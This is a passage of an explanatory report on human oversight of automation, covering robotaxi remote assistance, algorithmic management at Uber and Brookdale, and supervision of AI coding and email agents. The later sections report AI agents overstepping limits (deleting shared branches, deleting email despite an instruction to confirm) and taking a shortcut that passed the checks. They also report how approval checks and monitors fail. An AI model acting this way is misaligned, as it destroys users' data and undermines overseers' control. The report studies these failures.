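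Fewer requests for help can also mean that the driving software has improved. Waymo reported that its requests per mile had fallen materially as its software improved, and that over 127 million miles its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. At Motional, help with unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026, after the cars became better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These percentages are shares of all remote interactions, so they do not show how much the total fell.

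Waymo forecasts demand for remote assistance by city, time of day and expected mileage, and expects its staffing to change in line with the falling rate of requests. This is sensible for ordinary days, but an emergency can increase requests to many times their usual number. If better software halved the usual requests and the company halved the pool, half as many assistants would be available in an unfamiliar emergency. They would also have less practice, unless the company made up for it with simulations.

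Zoox told Markey that it monitors its assistants' workload in real time. When they are overloaded, it can bring in more assistants, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis is unusual because it adjusts the machines' work to the people available. The letter does not give the workload at which Zoox does this.

### A wrong answer in Austin

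At about 7:55 on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

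The report is preliminary and gives no reason for the wrong answer. The images may have been unclear, or the assistant may have misread them or answered too quickly. Waymo measures its assistants on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them some incentive to be quick, but there is no evidence that haste played a part. The case does not prove that the car misled the assistant.

Markey's office suggested that a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence might be to blame. A slow connection is an unlikely cause, because the car had been standing still and the arms were still out when it drove off, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have hidden them. The assistant was in Michigan, not overseas, although the NTSB did not say what licence the assistant held.

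The case weakens all seven companies' assurance that a car will ignore dangerous advice. A driving system can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But this car's system sent the assistant a factual question that it could not answer with confidence, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply. The car had correctly stopped, and the assistant's reply resolved the uncertainty that was keeping it stopped.

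Reducing the number of requests would not necessarily prevent such violations. A month earlier, Waymo had told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update after similar incidents. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asked when a company should take cars out of service if it knows they are breaking the rules of the road. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, but Waymo refused. The assistants answered questions about one car at a time, and only the company's managers could stop the fleet.

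In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

### Rules for remote assistants

Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Companies set their own rules on delay, qualifications and working hours. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Markey called for federal oversight when he published his office's report in March, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

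California went further with Senate Bill 1246. The California Legislature's analysis of an early version describes a minimum of one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis, while another analysis gives one for every five. Waymo would need 1,000 or 600 people on duty, instead of 70, to meet those ratios across its fleet of 3,000.

The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio of assistants to cars ignores how often cars request help per hour, trip or mile. This is right on an ordinary day, because a fleet that rarely requests help needs few assistants. The ratio matters more when every car requests help at once. If each request took one minute, the last car would wait about three minutes with one assistant for every three cars, and about 43 minutes with Waymo's 70 assistants for 3,000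 cars. Legislators would have to decide whether protection against such a rare event justifies paying hundreds of people who would usually have nothing to do and would therefore face the vigilance problem themselves.

A later version of the bill instead required manufacturers to maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, according to the California Legislature. This capacity prevents requests from getting lost or stuck on the network, but a car with a perfect connection can still wait in a queue if there are too few assistants. The same version required remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California, whereas the early version had applied such a rule to assistants too. It also required companies to send out local technicians immediately after a crash or a request from emergency officials, which provides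 another way to move a car when remote help fails.

The bill became law in the autumn. It allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from 2028 (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Dave Cortese, had argued that first responders "cannot be left waiting on hold" (Office of Senator Dave Cortese, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook*). The 30-minute limit is lenient by that standard. In the example with 20 assistants, new requests would face a 30-minute wait only after the surge had lasted an hour.

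The law professor Matthew Wansley wants regulators to look for such weaknesses before an emergency occurs. His essay *Backroom Drivers* treats remote assistance as safety-critical even when the assistant only gives advice, and lists a surge of requests among its risks. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026), he proposes adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing, but would let companies choose how to manage the risks.

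Companies could simulate a power cut to measure how many requests the cars send, how long assistants take to handle each one and the longest time any car waits. They could do this without publishing their everyday request rates, which they regard as trade secrets. Geofencing, which uses electronic boundaries to control where cars may go, would reduce the number of requests. In the queue example, keeping a third of the cars out of the affected streets would cut requests from 30 a minute to the 20 that the assistants can handle. The company would have to set the boundaries early, because a car already waiting at a dark junction may need an answer before it can leave.

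## Dispatch and scheduling software at work, and the managers who can override it

At Waymo, software assigns requests for help from stopped cars to remote assistants. Taxi platforms, shops and warehouses use software to assign rides, shifts and tasks, as dispatchers or local managers used to do. This is part of *algorithmic management*, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. A driver who thought his dispatcher had made a mistake could argue with him, but when a program assigns the rides, the driver has to find someone who understands the assignment and has the power to change it.

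### What managers report

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) gives the first representative figures across several countries on the use of software to manage workers. The OECD surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about 15 uses of software, including allocating schedules, assigning clients to workers and sanctioning poor performance. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one such tool. The average was 79% in the four European countries, and the figure for Japan was 40%.

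The OECD's definition includes even software that only collects data about workers. Other surveys have produced much lower figures. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) gives an average of 51.3% from Eurobarometer and 14.5% of firms from a 2024 survey of European enterprises. It advises caution because the surveys asked different people different questions.

Among managers whose firms used the tools, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. A manager who cannot follow the logic can still correct an obvious mistake, such as a shift assigned to someone on holiday. She will have more trouble judging an assignment that merely looks odd, because the software may be wrong or may be using information she does not have. Unclear accountability gives her a reason to leave the odd assignment alone, since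 people are more likely to blame her for a bad result if she has changed the assignment.

However, most managers reported neither problem, and 60% thought the software had improved their decisions. The OECD attributes this to more information, faster decisions and greater autonomy for managers, which is the opposite of being sidelined. But the managers were rating their own decisions, and the workers they managed did not take part.

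### The Uber and Ola judgments

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The court therefore had to determine how much people had contributed to the decisions.

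Four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts for suspected fraud. In the other two cases, drivers in Britain wanted Uber and Ola to disclose data about them and explain how the software used it. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the court found that several kinds of decision met the legal test for automated decision-making, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring the probability that a driver was committing fraud, and deactivating accounts.

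Uber denied that software alone had deactivated the four drivers. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, software flagged possible fraud, and a specialised team then investigated using internal protocols and its own experience. Uber deactivated an account only if two team members agreed. In March 2021 the lower court had accepted this process as meaningful human involvement. WageIndicator's summary of that ruling, *March 2021*, also describes the two-person rule.

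The Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers in London, and it treated the deactivations as solely automated. The reviewers had no personal contact with the drivers. Uber gave no example of the team contacting and speaking to a driver before making its final decision, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

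Under the two-person rule, either reviewer can save the driver's account, but a second reviewer doesn't help when the file they both read doesn't show the mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reviewer independently recognises 60% of mistaken flags. Both would miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), and only those drivers would wrongly lose their accounts. Now suppose that half of all mistaken flags look exactly like fraud on the screen, and only the driver could explain them. The reviewers would confirm all of that half and 16% of the other half, or 58% of mistaken flags altogether. A third reviewer reading the same file would reduce this only to about 53%.

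Uber's reviewers had access to the cases and the authority to leave an account open, but they seem to have lacked awareness because they did not hear the driver's side. Uber had designed their job without a conversation with the driver, which might have changed their minds. The problem came from that design, not from automated allocation moving them away from a point where they could intervene.

A reviewer could take a day over a deactivation and still restore the account, but a passenger will not wait while someone reviews a ride assignment. People can therefore realistically correct only the rule that assigns rides, and drivers need to know that rule before they can object to it. According to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, the court rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions.

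Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023, a court in Amsterdam ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Netherlands*, 2023). At that rate, €584,000 is equivalent to 146 days of delay.

WIE International, a Dutch foundation, has since brought a class action on behalf of people who have driven for Uber in seven European countries since December 2020. In an extract from its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation argues that Uber unlawfully sets drivers' pay and assigns their rides without human intervention. It wants Uber to stop, destroy the personal data used for these systems and compensate the drivers.

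Economists working for the foundation estimated that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset now earned less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In a British dataset, 66.7% had lost an average of £5,337. These are one side's preliminary estimates, based on data the foundation obtained through access requests, so the drivers may not be typical. If the Dutch estimate is right, a slight majority of the drivers in that dataset earned as much per hour as before or more.

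### Human review under the Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) requires platforms that manage people with software to provide human oversight and human review. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

Uber's process for deactivating accounts shows how a company could appear to fulfil such a duty without giving workers much protection. Uber had a specialised team, a protocol and a rule that two people must agree, but it still lost in court. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, treats the ruling as guidance on what genuine human involvement should include. An inspector could ask whether reviewers hear from the worker before they decide, and whether the company can show cases where a review changed the outcome.

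Reviewers rarely need to reverse the decisions of accurate software, so a low rate of reversals does not prove that they are missing mistakes. But a company that cannot produce a single reversal among thousands of reviews should have to explain how it knows its reviewers would notice a mistake.

The directive concerns platforms, while many firms in the OECD survey are ordinary employers. The EU AI Act covers only tools that use AI, and many scheduling programs do not. Debate about wider legislation has been especially active in Europe since Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for an initiative on algorithmic management. The OECD lists workers' right to information and a possible ban on collecting certain data among the subjects under discussion.

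### How often managers override a schedule

Managers who schedule shifts often have much more practical power than Uber's reviewers. In a study of 99 million shifts, managers overrode the AI-generated schedule for 84% of the shifts, according to Indeavor's *AI Powered Analytics*, a blog post that cites a Harvard Business write-up of the research. Indeavor, which sells scheduling software, blames the overrides on poor data, a problem it offers to solve. The figure probably comes from a 2025 working paper by Kwon, Moreno and Raman on inaccurate inputs to scheduling software, cited in *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*.

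If managers change five shifts out of six, the software only drafts the roster, and managers still decide who works when. But that proportion does not show how large the changes were or whether they were improvements. Moving a start time by 15 minutes could count the same as replacing the worker.

If a manager fills 200 shifts each week and spends two minutes on each override, overriding 84% of them takes her more than five and a half hours. In a busy week she may correct only the worst mistakes, so the override rate could fall just when the schedule fits the shop worst. Anyone watching only the rate might then conclude that the software had improved.

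Company headquarters can also take away a manager's control over the roster while leaving her the right to change it. In research at the clothing retailer Gap, one manager had four days' notice of a visit from corporate leaders and had to add 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare the store. She could still edit every shift, but she could not plan for the visit until she was told about it. Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules* uses such cases to argue that decisions that seem unrelated to scheduling can make schedules unstable.

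In the fulfilment centres described in *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), software tracked workers and calculated their "productivity rates", and managers played a large part in resolving discrepancies. The study calls these managers "context probers". It also cites research by Craig Gent, who found that managers had become more absent from the shop floor as companies adopted algorithmic management, and that the logic of these systems alienated managers as well as workers. A manager who is rarely on the floor can still correct a worker's record, but she has seen less of what happened and must rely more on the record she is supposed to check.

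### When overrides help and when they do harm

Managers have information that the software lacks. Gallino and Apaolaza (2026), in *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*, point out that only a store manager can know who is juggling childcare or has a two-hour commute, much as staff at London's ambulance stations knew which vehicles were standing outside. Overrides that use this knowledge can be worthwhile. *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (Kwon, 2024) includes a chapter, written with Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo, on how managers can raise labour productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff.

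Overrides can also make things worse. In a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. The overrides increased profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced them on mature and declining ones. A plausible reason is that the tool had less history to draw on when a product was new, so the merchants' information was more useful. The experiment concerned products, but the same reasoning would favour a manager's judgement in a newly opened store and the software's in a store where little has changed for years.

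People may also overreact after seeing the software fail. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* summarises research that found planners made larger adjustments when an AI forecast had performed poorly. Overreaction can make plans unstable and take managers' time away from more valuable decisions.

Even an override that helps the store may harm its staff. Kwon argues in another chapter of the dissertation that inconsistent schedules may help managers match staff to demand, but can also increase lateness and absence. A manager who changes shifts every week to match customer numbers may therefore lose some of the benefit.

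The best argument for limiting managers' discretion is fairness, because a manager who can rearrange a shift for a parent can also give her friends the best shifts. Gallino and Apaolaza analysed 280 million shifts worked by 1.3 million people at 20 American retail chains, and measured whether some employees had shorter notice, worse shifts or fewer approved requests than colleagues in the same store. These differences were among the strongest predictors of turnover on the coasts, while irregular schedules mattered more in the Midwest and the South. A program that applies one rule to everybody could reduce favouritism, but it might also reject a parent's request for a different shift unless the rule accounted for childcare.

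The chains' approval rates for schedule changes ranged from under half to nearly all requests. Those that approved a high proportion and gave ample notice had almost half the turnover of less flexible chains. Yet the chain with the lowest turnover approved only two-thirds. The companies also differ in pay and working conditions, so these comparisons cannot show that approving more requests would reduce turnover. In the OECD survey, managers in the United States commonly thought that software reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

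Companies can learn from overrides instead of just allowing or forbidding them. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* examined 19,417 combinations of product and store in a supermarket chain whose software recommended what to order. Managers consistently changed the recommendations, perhaps because their incentives differed from the software's objective of minimising costs, or because they thought the recommendations were poor. The study used these changes to devise a way of improving the software. Companies can learn from overrides in this way only if managers make them openly.

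### When managers pay for overriding: Brookdale

Most of this evidence concerns pay, fairness, profit or staff turnover. In a care home, understaffing can also endanger residents, because there may be nobody nearby when one falls. The most detailed account of scheduling software in care homes is The Washington Post's *Assisted living managers say an algorithm prevented hiring enough staff* (2024), an investigation of Brookdale, the largest American operator of homes for older people. It draws on court records, internal documents and interviews with more than 35 current and former employees. It is journalism about a company in litigation and includes no measured comparison between homes that followed the software and homes that did not.

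Brookdale's system, Service Alignment, began with people timing caregivers with stopwatches as they made beds or changed residents. The software added up the minutes that the residents of a building needed and converted the total into staff. In its simplest form, the calculation is

staff = total task minutes ÷ minutes in a shift

Like the assignment problem that sends the panel operator into the field, this calculation counts tasks but not the need for someone to be present. Suppose residents in four separate buildings need 1,200 minutes of care during an eight-hour shift. Dividing by 480 gives 2.5, so the home schedules three caregivers. They have time for every task, but at least one building is always without a caregiver, and on average each building can have one for at most 75% of the shift.

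Managers described staffing software that did not account for homes with several buildings. At a home in Florida, the software recommended fewer caregivers than there were buildings. Greg Brown left a Denver home three months after taking charge of it. He said he left because the software did not account for the home's four buildings or the danger of leaving some of them unattended.

Brookdale also combined jobs, so its "universal caregivers" did laundry, cleaned and served meals as well as looking after residents. In 2013 its chief executive told analysts that the company was trying to find "useful things" for staff to do overnight while they kept residents safe. Patricia McNeal, who managed a Brookdale home in Jacksonville, Florida, said a resident of the memory care unit once wandered outside at about 11:30 p.m. while her caregiver was doing laundry. Staff found her in a wooded area at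 nearly seven the next morning.

Former Brookdale employees told The Washington Post that managers who scheduled more people than the software advised had to propose a plan of correction, and that those who did so repeatedly risked losing part of their annual bonus. Brookdale called this inaccurate and said that the software was a resource and that local managers set staffing as they saw fit. A federal judge's ruling in a California lawsuit gives the company's account some support. The judge refused class-action status for some claims, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown that the homes were "similarly staffed".

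If the former employees are right, a manager could have the access, authority, awareness, time and skill to intervene and still have a good reason not to. A bonus penalty removes none of these, so it is not sidelining in the strict sense, but it may have the same effect on the roster.

The pressure also seems to have been mostly toward lower staffing. When Brookdale extended the software to more homes, it sometimes calculated that a home needed more people. A senior director then told regional managers that no home would get more than two additional full-time employees, whatever the software recommended. She later told The Washington Post that she meant her message to help managers evaluate the new recommendations and adjust them to residents' needs.

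In the autumn of 2020, McNeal asked her superiors for more staff. When none came, she hid her override of the software by scheduling extra workers as "training" staff without approval. Brookdale fired her for it, according to documents the newspaper reviewed, although the company disputes her account. The label also made the records misleading, because anyone using them to check the software would see a home that managed with the recommended number of caregivers while training several more.

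A few weeks after McNeal's dismissal, an 89-year-old resident with dementia, Louise Walker, fell in her room and later died. She had been alone for two hours and 40 minutes, although staff were supposed to check on residents at least every two hours. State investigators cited the home for neglect. The software may have contributed, but a medication technician had also gone home early with permission, and the remaining caregiver waited 40 minutes before calling a non-emergency ambulance. Brookdale denied responsibility, and its lawyers pointed out that the family's own medical expert could not say that a faster response would have saved her.

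Staff records are hard to interpret even when nobody hides anything. In another lawsuit, an expert for the plaintiffs found that seven Brookdale homes in North Carolina had each fallen below the state's minimum for care staff in at least 10% of shifts between 2016 and 2022. Brookdale's expert replied that the analysis left out people such as cooks, who clocked in under another department but helped with care when they had time. Those people may well have helped, but a cook can't watch a resident who tends to fall while preparing dinner.

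Some managers got the software's recommendation changed. At a Brookdale home in Chicago, the lifts were so small that staff needed more trips to take residents to dinner than the software allowed for. The company sent someone to measure how long the trips took, and then restored the previous staffing level.

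## AI agents and the people who approve their actions

People who supervise an AI agent often see much less than a care-home manager at Brookdale, who could at least see how many caregivers the software recommended. The agent splits a goal into steps, and the agent and the software around it determine which steps a person sees, when the agent stops to ask, whom it asks, and what it reports only in a final summary.

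*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) treats the oversight of agents as a problem of allocating scarce human attention. One person can follow one agent closely but not hundreds, so somebody has to set an *escalation policy* that determines when an agent must stop for a person and when it may continue. Foster adds that the agent itself may need to judge whether to escalate. In that case the agent is also a task allocator, because it decides when to ask a person to check its work.

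### One coding task, from instruction to approval

Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. The AI company Anthropic says that people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on a log of real incidents. In one, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code that colleagues may still need. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that fitted a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on his own machine.

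The mode determines which actions the developer reviews. With manual approval, the developer must agree before the agent changes a file or runs a command. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the riskier actions instead.

| Step | Manual approval | Auto mode | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and search the code | No prompt | No check | Interrupt |
| Edit files in the project | Prompt | No check | Interrupt, or undo the edit later |
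| Run the tests | Prompt | Automated check | Interrupt |
| Delete branches on the server | Prompt | Automated check | Refuse if a prompt appears; afterwards, perhaps nothing |
| Report the result | Summary | Summary | Inspect the changes and reject them |

The developer can also intervene earlier, when he words the request or asks for a plan. If he had mentioned only the branches on his own machine, the agent would have had less to guess.

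In auto mode, the checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. A fast first pass tends to block, and a slower second pass re-examines the commands the first one flagged. The checking model should block the command to delete the branches, because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible. The agent then receives the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer method. It calls the developer back after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

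On a large task, one agent may give instructions to others. These instructions look like a user's to the agents that receive them, so a deletion that no person requested can appear fully authorised. Anthropic therefore also checks tasks when one agent hands them to another.

Agents also stop when no rule requires them to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 completed turns, each running from a user's message to the agent's next stop. Common reasons for Claude Code to stop included offering a choice between approaches (35% of cases) and seeking approval for an action (11%). Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, though Anthropic cautioned that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

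### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* means that people stop paying close attention to what they approve because they get so many requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because a perfectly attentive developer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless and useful. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than permission prompts, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

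Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because even testers who had seen few prompts missed about 83%.

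The testers also added little as a second check. They caught six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate from 89% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, so developers guarding their own work may do better. The check is also less reliable on harder cases. Anthropic had reported that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted. When it missed one, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

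About 62% of users had already bypassed the approval prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans. Developers kept the authority to stop any command but no longer saw most commands before they ran, which comes close to sidelining them. If they would have caught only about one in seven dangerous commands, most of them lost little protection, though those who had read every prompt carefully lost more unless they switched back to manual approval.

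Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In figures Anthropic published in February, when manual approval was still the default, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interpreted this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder instead stressed that experienced users did not intervene much more often.

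The reasons for interrupting only partly support Anthropic's interpretation. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People can interrupt only what they are watching, and by early January one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

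### Checking without finding the fault

A person who does stop to check may look in the wrong place. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. An agent wrote the code, and the participants could read it, run it, change it or question the agent. In two tasks the code was correct. In two others it failed the automatic tests, and a comment pointed to the fault. In the remaining two it had a "silent defect", which passed the tests but broke a less obvious requirement. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

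They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. (One of the 72 results was missing.) They had nearly always done some checking of their own, but much of it could not have revealed the defect:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
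| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through these stages, for example by editing the code directly.

In one task, the code was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A log that recorded only whether somebody had checked, and not how, would show human oversight in 92% of the cases.

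Participants also usually did not know when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After seeing their results from the first three tasks, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. In the second half, more of their checks addressed what could go wrong in the particular task, though they did not check more often.

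Visible failures also made people more alert, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the real drop may be much smaller.

The participants had the code in front of them and full authority to change it, so distance cannot explain what they missed. Skill explains some of it, since beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The overall rate is a poor guide to ordinary work, because Dissanayake and colleagues planted the defects themselves and the proportion fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another.

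### What an overseer has to see

Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that evaluates agents. It names four components of oversight that these checks require. *Knowledge* means adequately understanding what the agent can do and how it fails. *Observation* means seeing enough of its work, including the intermediate steps. *Control* means being able to direct it, for instance by limiting its access to data. *Intervention* means stepping in while this still helps, and it depends on the other three, since an operator with a pause button also has to be able to tell when to press it.

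Passi and Singh found that companies put more effort into intervention, and sometimes control, than into knowledge and observation. One reason is that adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done.

In one of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer was within the permitted error, and the scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

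Reviewing everything agents do is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

The laboratory's lead researcher on the project had a much quicker check for a task about leg movements. He plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they did not, something had already gone wrong. But this check could miss indexing errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooked the difference could attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looked plausible.

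This evidence comes from specialists who mostly examined the agents' work afterwards. It shows what a supervisor needs to see, but not how often ordinary users miss it.

### A stop command that did not work

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars, and told it to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages without asking. Yue knew she needed to stop it, but she had to run to the computer that hosted it. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. She had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

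According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during "context compaction", which shortens the history of a long task to fit within the amount of text a model can handle at once. The details come from Yue's own account, and descriptions of the damage differ. The database describes an attempt to delete emails, while a conference speaker whom Ahmed quotes said the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

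Yue's approval step existed only as a sentence in the agent's working text. Foster recommends enforcing important limits outside the agent, in a small mechanism that blocks any action that breaks them, whatever the agent proposes. If the mail service had required Yue's confirmation before deleting anything, losing the sentence would not have mattered.

Task allocation did not sideline Yue, since nobody had assigned her to be away from her computer. But people use such agents so that they can do something else. Anthropic reports that Nuro, the driverless-car company, runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the finished work in the morning. This is safe if everything the agents do can wait until morning for review, but if an action has to be stopped sooner, nobody may be awake to stop it.

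### When agents hand work to people

A field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba shows how having other work affects supervisors' attention. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. For the second half of the month, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard enquiries, which made up less than 10% of all chats, and handled the other chats themselves. The other 345 workers handled all their chats without the agent.

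Software monitored the agent's chats and handed one to its supervisor when the agent could not solve the problem or the customer was becoming frustrated. Supervisors could also decide to take over a chat themselves.

The agent reduced the average length of chats, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to the types of chat it handled. Supervisors preserved the quality of service when the software called them to a technical problem. They did less well when it called them to a frustrated customer, and they put in less effort, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Supervisors who stepped in before the frustration built up did better.

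Meanwhile, without being told to, the supervisors shifted their attention from the agent's chats to their own, which they switched away from less often. Service in their own chats improved, and overall quality did not change materially. A manager who looked only at the averages would have seen faster service with no apparent loss of quality.

Pay may have contributed. Wang and colleagues report that workers earned a quality bonus for chats they handled themselves but were paid by volume for the agent's chats. This difference in pay would not explain why the same supervisors made more effort with technical problems than with frustrated customers.

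In this experiment the agent only passed work to people when it failed. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, put language models in the manager's place. They asked 800 people and 21 models to assign tasks to either a human or an AI worker, given how accurate each would be and how much the human would enjoy the task. They modelled the choices as

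P(assign to the human) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × (human accuracy − AI accuracy) + β₂ × enjoyment)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The ratio β₁ ÷ β₂ is the number of points of enjoyment that make up for one point of accuracy.

When the study specified the stakes, people's ratio rose from 2.96 at low stakes to 6.11 at high stakes. If the AI was five points more accurate at a high-stakes task, the human needed an enjoyment score of about 31 out of 100 for people to be as likely to choose her as the AI. For 11 of the 21 models, the ratio at high stakes was above 20, so even an enjoyment score of 100 would not have offset the same gap.

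The choices were hypothetical, and the formula has no term for whether somebody could take over if the AI failed. A manager with these preferences would give high-stakes work to the AI whenever it was slightly more accurate, so people would get the least practice at the tasks where taking over matters most. The models might choose differently if their instructions mentioned this problem, but the experiment did not test that.

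*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) tested language models as managers of 20 simulated workflows with human and AI workers. In projects with many actions, such as launching an airline, a manager that assigned every task at the start achieved more of its goals than one that reasoned about each next move. Assigning tasks in bulk reduced the delays that arose when later tasks had to wait for human actions. Human approval also delays the tasks that follow it, so an agent judged on completed work would gain by needing fewer approvals.

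### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take, so someone has to judge its actions while it works. Like Bainbridge's plant operator, this person loses practice at the task she has handed over, and the agent produces more material than she can read. She comes to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting any code that passes its tests.

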